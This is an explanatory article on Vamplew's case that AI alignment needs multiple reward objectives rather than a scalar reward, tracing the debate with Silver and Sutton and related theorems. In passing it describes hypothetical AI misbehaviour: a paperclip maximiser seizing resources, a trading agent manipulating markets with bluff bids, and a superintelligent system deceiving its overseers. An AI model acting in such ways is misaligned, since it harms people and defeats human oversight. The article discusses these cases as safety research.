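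These scores also cover only the training period. By the end of training, the two rules differed very little. The smooth function did better because it made fewer serious mistakes while learning, which matters much more for a robot that learns in someone's home than for one that learns in simulation. The score is a weighted sum that counts one unit of alignment as 10 to 50 units of performance, depending on the task. Smith and colleagues call this weighting arbitrary, and a different one might have changed the ranking.

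Vamplew's influence on Smith and colleagues is well documented. They cite the 2018 paper for the claim that alignment has multiple objectives, and they test a rule that Vamplew helped develop. He also advised them and supplied the code for the experiments, and he was one of ten people they thanked for reviewing the forum essay. A journal version of the experiments followed in 2022.

Some safety organisations also took an interest. Founders Pledge and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave small grants. The Founders Pledge grant pays for a research assistant to work on multi-objective methods, starting with what Federation University calls "very small problems". In 2022 Vamplew and Dazeley became the first Australians to join a community of AI safety researchers run by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks to humanity's future. Vamplew says the goal is to publish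 methods that industry might later adopt, since large technology companies build most of the AI that people use.

He must have begun looking into safety before 2018, the year the university gives, because the paper was already online in 2017.

### Uptake in machine ethics

Many machine ethics researchers now use several rewards to build agents that take moral considerations into account. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a multi-objective model as a popular way to add a moral dimension to a task, and *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a vector reward to keep ethical trade-offs explicit. Both papers fit Vamplew's argument, but the approach's popularity is not evidence that he caused it.

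Manel Rodriguez-Soto, Maite Lopez-Sanchez and Juan Rodriguez-Aguilar have done much of this work. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, lists several of their papers, including one on designing environments in which agents learn to behave ethically. Rădulescu and Nowé, from the MORL community in Brussels, co-wrote Rodriguez-Soto's 2026 article on aligning agents with value systems. This connects the group to Vamplew's colleagues, but not to his 2018 argument. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) cites the group and two of Vamplew's works that supply technical tools for machine ethics, the 2011 paper on evaluating algorithms and the 2013 survey.

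Vamplew and Dazeley have also worked on the subject directly, with three researchers in Madrid. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) note that people may agree on what a value means but disagree on how much it matters. In their method, each member of a group compares pairs of behaviours, choosing which one better serves each value and which they prefer overall. The algorithm uses these answers to learn one reward for each value, cluster people with similar priorities, and train a policy for each cluster.

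One test involved 15 simulated firefighters who balanced professional procedure against saving lives no matter what. The algorithm's clusters matched the individual firefighters' preferences on about 97% of the test comparisons, compared with 92% for an existing method. In a driving task adapted from Rodriguez-Soto's 2026 article, with 28 simulated agents and three values, the figures were about 91% and 89%. In the firefighter task, only 47% of the clusters' policies lay exactly on the known Pareto front, although most of the others were close to it.

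Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite the 2018 paper for the claim that alignment should be a multi-objective problem. But they follow other work in the field in representing each person's priorities as a weighted sum, and leave non-linear priorities for later. They also gave every simulated agent weighted-sum priorities, so none of the agents could have preferred the care robot's middle response. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover the weights when priorities are weighted sums, but they can't show whether people's values work that way, which is the question the 2018 paper raised.

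Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, reached part of the argument separately in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which does not cite Vamplew. He points out that RL, which maximises total reward, suits moral theories that maximise something, such as utilitarianism. It is less clear how RL can fit theories on which people need only enough of certain goods, or have rights that no amount of general benefit can override. So the choice of technical method may limit which values a designer can build in.

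Thresholds look like a natural answer to both difficulties. Gabriel does not propose vector rewards, and the nearest method he discusses is constrained optimisation, in which an agent maximises reward within fixed limits. He calls it perhaps the most promising approach to rights, but notes that designers must specify the limits fully in advance and that agents tend to respect them only approximately. Both problems also apply to the care robot's threshold.

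### Uptake in training language models

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard method gives each answer a single score, although users want answers that are helpful, harmless, accurate and short, and these aims can conflict.

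Researchers have proposed many ways to use several scores, often by weighting them. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes methods that combine several reward models by linear scalarisation, and credits the technique to earlier work outside MORL, including Caruana's in 1997. *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (2025) describes other methods, which train a separate model for each value and then merge the models using weights set in advance. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also treats human values as having several dimensions, but credits Chakraborty, Xiong and their colleagues with turning this into a problem about vectors. It adds that widely used RLHF systems do not work this way.

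Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that "human-aligned artificial intelligence is fundamentally a multi-objective problem" and cite the 2018 paper for it. None of them has written with Vamplew in the work covered here, and their paper appeared at a leading machine-learning conference, so the premise has reached at least some researchers outside his circle.

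However, their method draws little on his work. At each step of training, they calculate which change to the model would most improve helpfulness and which would most improve harmlessness. If the two changes conflict, applying their weighted average can improve one objective at the expense of the other. Their algorithm adjusts the average to help the objective that is gaining least, then caps the adjustment so that no objective counts for more than the user's weight for it. They adapted the algorithm from a method for training one model on several tasks. In tests on summarising text and on safety, with models from three families, their algorithm produced better trade-offs than the methods they compared it with.

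Chen and colleagues criticise weighted sums because they can give poor directions during training, whereas Vamplew objects that they can leave a good compromise out of reach. Users of Chen and colleagues' method still state what they want as a set of weights, and the paper proves that wherever training settles, the weighted sum of the losses has also levelled off. Chen and colleagues adopt Vamplew's premise that alignment has several objectives, but not his conclusion that an agent needs a non-linear rule. They cite him in one sentence, while Smith and colleagues tested his rule on his own test problems, but the two papers would count equally in a citation count.

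## Is a single reward number enough, and how was Vamplew's critique answered?

RL researchers have long asked whether one number can represent any goal. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, answered yes in 2004 with his reward hypothesis. As quoted in Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, it holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a scalar signal that the agent receives.

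In *Reward is enough*, Sutton and three colleagues (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a bolder hypothesis, that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. They called this the reward-is-enough hypothesis. In one of their examples, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger must still recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the place. In another, an agent earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To get as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new ones, and build a corporation. They offer the hypothesis as a conjecture, and point to programs such as AlphaZero, which discovered new openings in Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

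Silver and colleagues separate the two easily confused hypotheses in a footnote. The reward hypothesis is about which goals a scalar reward can express, and the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about which abilities an agent picks up while pursuing one such goal. Even if someone found a goal that no scalar reward could express, an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might still become very intelligent.

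Neither idea leaves much room for MORL. Silver and colleagues argue that multi-objective learning is a special case, which a solution to the general problem of maximising reward would cover. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) report that Sutton told them "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem" after a talk they gave in 2015. They published this recollection years later, during a dispute with him, but it fits his published views.

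### The twelve-author reply

Vamplew, Smith and ten colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They first had to show that they weren't attacking a straw man, since the reward-is-enough hypothesis does not contain the word "scalar". But Silver and colleagues define reward as a scalar elsewhere in their paper, and say that it can represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

The reply, published in a journal in 2022, grants that a scalar reward may be enough for some abilities, including imitation and basic language, but its authors doubt that it is enough for others. For example, someone trying to persuade a friend may also want to keep the friend's trust, and has to balance the two goals.

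They then bring up the familiar limit of weighted sums. An obvious way around it, which Vamplew and colleagues discuss in the forum post, is to combine the objectives with a non-linear function and give the agent the result. Suppose a cleaning robot's first priority is to end the day with a safety score of at least 5, and its second is to clean as much as possible. It may have 6 points at noon and only 4 by evening, so the designer can't reward it at noon for meeting the threshold. She has to track the scores outside the agent and give it a single reward at the end of the day.

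With so little feedback, the robot learns slowly. It also needs to see its running scores to choose well, which raises the problem of rewards after deployment. And it can learn only to maximise the average of each day's utility (ESR), which doesn't help a user who cares about the utility of the average daily scores (SER). The forum post concedes that slow learning does not contradict the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which does not specify how fast an agent learns.

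Vamplew's group also repeats the 2018 paper's point that an agent with several learned policies can adapt immediately when people's values change. An agent trained on a single scalar reward has seen only the old reward, so it has to learn a new policy and will behave badly in the meantime, although it can keep what it has learned about how the world works.

### Animals, people and evolution

Vamplew and colleagues reason that if vector rewards are useful, evolution should have produced animals that have them. They point out that animals have separate drives for food, water, sex and company, and that even salt intake depends on several signals, from taste receptors to sensors that monitor the blood. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. People also hold moral values, such as equality and loyalty, that they can't reduce to one another.

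The reply also considers whether the brain has a single reward signal. Dopamine, the obvious candidate, seems to signal the difference between expected and actual reward, so a fully expected reward releases none. One brain region may convert different goods into a "common currency", but the exchange rate changes, since food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one.

This is good evidence that animals have several motives, but weaker evidence against scalar reward. The changing trade-off between motives rules out fixed weights, but a scalar reward can depend on the state, so it can be higher for food when the animal is hungry. Silver and colleagues count an agent's body as part of its environment, which makes hunger part of the state.

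The reply also makes a large concession. It accepts that evolution selects only for reproductive fitness yet produced animals with many motives, and that an artificial agent trained on a scalar reward might likewise develop its own internal rewards. It argues that the agent would have to change its own internal structure to do so, and that designers would find it more practical to build in several objectives from the start. That may be good engineering advice, but it gives up the claim that a scalar reward can't produce an agent with many motives.

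### Pebbles and paperclips

Vamplew and colleagues worry mainly about safety. They compare the pebble collector with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector's growing abilities as good news and do not discuss the danger. Vamplew and colleagues argue that even if scalar reward could produce general intelligence, it would be the wrong way to build it.

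A less dramatic example is software that trades electricity for households with solar panels. If its only reward is the household's comfort and savings, it may learn to manipulate the market with bluff bids. A separate objective for honest trading would penalize such bids.

The pebble collector is dangerous mostly because it has a bad goal, though. An agent with two objectives, pebbles and seashells, would be just as dangerous. Extra objectives help when they represent things people care about and the agent can't easily trade them away. A designer could put some of the same considerations into a scalar reward. The reply is more convincing when it argues that this would be harder to get right and harder to check.

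The proposed remedy is a review-and-adjust cycle. The agent learns a set of policies that covers the possible trade-offs, someone selects one, the agent carries it out, and an overseer reviews the result. What happens next depends on what went wrong:

| What the review finds | What the overseer changes |
|---|---|
| The agent made a trade-off people dislike | The choice of policy, with no retraining |
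| The agent misjudged the results of its actions | The agent's training |
| Nobody had included an objective that matters | The system's design |

Suppose a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. It should ask a responsible person, or shut down safely if it can't reach one. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there is no time for either, so the system has to act and report what it did for later review.

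An overseer can run such a review only if she understands what the system did. The authors acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow. They claim only that separate objectives would make it more transparent than a single objective would, and they say this wouldn't guarantee control.

### Objections from other critics

Others also criticised Silver and colleagues. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Roitblat called their claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". A reader of Vamplew's post on the forum LessWrong made a similar complaint, saying that if "reward" were replaced with "physics" throughout Silver's paper, its arguments would support the hypothesis that physics is enough equally well. This reader liked the multi-objective approach but wanted to go further and build models of aligned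 AI that don't depend purely on maximising reward.

Another commenter was less impressed by MORL. The commenter said that people know a great deal about human values that they would like to build into an AI's architecture and training, and asked why splitting the reward into several channels should be an especially interesting way to do that. They wanted an example of something useful that wasn't an obvious consequence of the split, and asked whether an AI would need other ways of learning about human values.

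Vamplew answered that RL may not be the best route to advanced AI, but that others would probably follow it because Silver's group was promoting it and had DeepMind's resources. If people do build AI this way, he argued, they need several objectives, because a scalar reward that covers everything is hard to specify, learn from and change. He also said multi-objective RL can be combined with other approaches. For example, a program could check actions against a set of ethical rules and supply the result as one entry in the reward vector. Designers could also give each ethical theory its own entry and have the agent look for a compromise when the theories conflict.

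This answers the question about other routes, since the vector can include information from any of them. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the split is obvious, because Vamplew mostly repeated the advantages listed in his post. Compromising between ethical theories is a more specific use, but someone would still have to decide how violations of different theories compare.

### What a scalar reward can't rank

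Skalse and Abate (2024) settled part of the dispute mathematically in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They asked when a single Markovian reward (one that depends only on the current state and action) can replace several rewards without changing how any two policies compare.

Suppose a rule ranks all policies by their expected total rewards on *k* objectives, with reward functions *R*₁ to *R*ₖ. Skalse and Abate prove that a scalar Markovian reward can give the same ranking only if a weighted sum, *w*₁*R*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*R*ₖ, does.

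The earlier coin toss between policies that score (1, 0) and (0, 1) shows why. If a user ranks policies by the lower of their two average scores, those two policies tie at 0 and the coin toss ranks above them at 0.5. A scalar reward that matches this ranking must give both policies the same total, *x*, but then the coin toss also averages *x* and can't rank higher.

The general proof uses the same idea. A policy's expected total is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state multiplied by how often the policy does so, with later occasions counting for less. Every such total is linear in these frequencies. Since *J*₁ to *J*ₖ are also such totals, a scalar total that depends only on *J*₁ to *J*ₖ must be a weighted sum of them.

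Thresholds and lexicographic orderings therefore have no scalar equivalent, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 result that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The theorem is about the whole ranking of policies. A designer who only wants one particular policy to come out best can always find a scalar reward for it, provided the policy is deterministic and ignores the past. The reward is 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, but think the ranking matters more. In a complex environment, training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to compare imperfect ones correctly. The 0-or-−1 reward is also not much use in practice, because the designer must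 already know what the agent should do in every state.

They prove a similar result about risk aversion, which economists model by applying to the total a function that makes each extra unit count for less. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice, no Markovian reward can reproduce such a function over every possible sequence of events. One may be able to in a particular environment, but the designer would have to know that environment in detail.

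Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities as well as weighted combinations of objectives. Skalse and Abate's theorems don't quite refute this claim, because Silver and colleagues allow the environment to base the reward on the whole history, which Skalse and Abate's definition of reward doesn't permit.

Skalse and Abate, who worked at Oxford, cite the 2013 survey and discuss the twelve-author reply, which they call "another important paper". They agree with the reply that MORL goes beyond scalar RL, but describe its arguments as qualitative and biological and their own as mathematical.

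### Is the goal at fault, or the axiom?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what conditions a person's preferences must meet for a scalar reward to be enough. They found five, four of which are the standard axioms of rational choice. Completeness means that she can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equal. Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Independence means that if she prefers A to B, she still does when a coin toss might replace either with the same third option. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in her preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

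Anyone who satisfies these four has a utility function over histories, which are records of everything the agent observed and did. A designer can reward the agent at each step for the change in utility, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole run. This weakens one objection in Vamplew's forum post, because the agent can receive rewards before the end of the run even if the utility function is non-linear. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

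Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to remove that dependence. In its simplest form, it requires that the person doesn't mind which of two equally likely histories gets an extra step at the start. They prove that a reward that depends only on the latest step, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent the person's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy all five axioms.

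Goals with a constraint can violate the independence axiom. In Bowling and colleagues' example, an agent chooses left (L) or right (R) twice and receives two scores. LL and RL score (1, −1), LR scores (0, −1) and RR scores (0, 1). The goal is to maximize the average first score while keeping the average second score at least 0. Option A is an even chance of RL or RR, option B is always LL, and option C is always RR.

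| Option | Average first score | Average second score | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half C | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

A beats B because B breaks the constraint. But when a coin toss replaces each with C half the time, both mixtures meet the constraint. The mixture containing B has the higher first score, so the preference reverses even though both options changed in the same way.

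A defender of the axioms can call this a fault in the goal. Suppose the second score measures safety, the designer picks the mixture of B and C, and the coin lands on B. She now faces an option that breaks her safety limit, and she would take A if she could choose again. Her goal leads her to make a plan that she will want to abandon halfway through.

A critic can answer that the independence axiom is at fault. Suppose a bus company must keep its fleet's average emissions under a legal cap, and the first score measures passengers carried. Whether the company should allow a dirty journey depends on how much the rest of the fleet emits, and the company has no reason to regret its plan when the dirty journey comes up. The defender might reply that the company cares about the fleet's whole year and should treat that year as a single history. Independence could then hold again, but the agent would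 have to keep track of the entire fleet.

Whether a scalar reward is enough depends on whether the user's goal falls under ESR or SER. Under ESR, she applies a non-linear utility function to each run. Her preferences then satisfy the four standard axioms, so a scalar reward can express her goal if the reward may depend on the past. If she instead applies the function to the average over runs (SER), her preferences will generally violate independence, and even a reward that depends on the past is not enough. The theoretical case against scalar reward is therefore strongest for goals like the bus company's. For a medical patient who cares about her own outcome, the case for vectors rests more on practical advantages, such as being able to change the trade-off later.

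Bowling and colleagues address Sutton's 2004 hypothesis and did not write their paper as an answer to Vamplew. In their passage on multiple objectives, they discuss Gábor and colleagues' 1998 paper and several later ones without naming Vamplew. But two of the four authors worked at DeepMind, and they thank Precup, a co-author of *Reward is enough*, for comments on a draft. One of the four, David Abel, was still presenting the five conditions in March 2025, according to the University of Edinburgh's *IPAB Seminar* (2025).

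### What Silver and Sutton said later

When an interviewer asked Sutton in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) why the paper said so little about how an agent builds a model of the world, he replied that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". On that reading, reward specifies what the agent should achieve but not how it works inside, so an agent with many internal motives is not a counterexample. This further weakens the argument from animal drives. Course slides from McGill University's *Reward is Enough* treat the 2021 paper as "a thought experiment" and suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be better wording, which leaves open whether a goal has to be a scalar.

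Four years later, two of the original authors, Silver and Sutton, came closer to Vamplew's concerns. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) says that pursuing a single reward signal "does not on the surface appear" to suit a general-purpose AI that users can steer. They suggest a neural network that selects and combines many signals according to what the user wants. It might combine heart rate, sleep and step count for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user's feedback then adjusts the combination over time. They also argue that signs of human concern could change the reward before a paperclip maximiser consumed the Earth's resources, although they don't guarantee perfect alignment.

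This resembles the review-and-adjust cycle in using many signals, a function that depends on the user, and corrections when people object. However, the network still combines the signals into a scalar before the agent receives its reward. When the combination changes, the agent may have to relearn its behaviour, which is the delay that Vamplew's group wanted to avoid by learning several policies in advance. Silver and Sutton do not cite Vamplew, so the resemblance doesn't show that he changed their minds. One critic in AI safety responded to the proposal with a forum post called *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

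Sutton still holds the reward hypothesis. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (August 2025) presented his design for an agent that learns continually and forms its own abstractions. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, the design assumes that every goal comes down to maximising a simple scalar reward.
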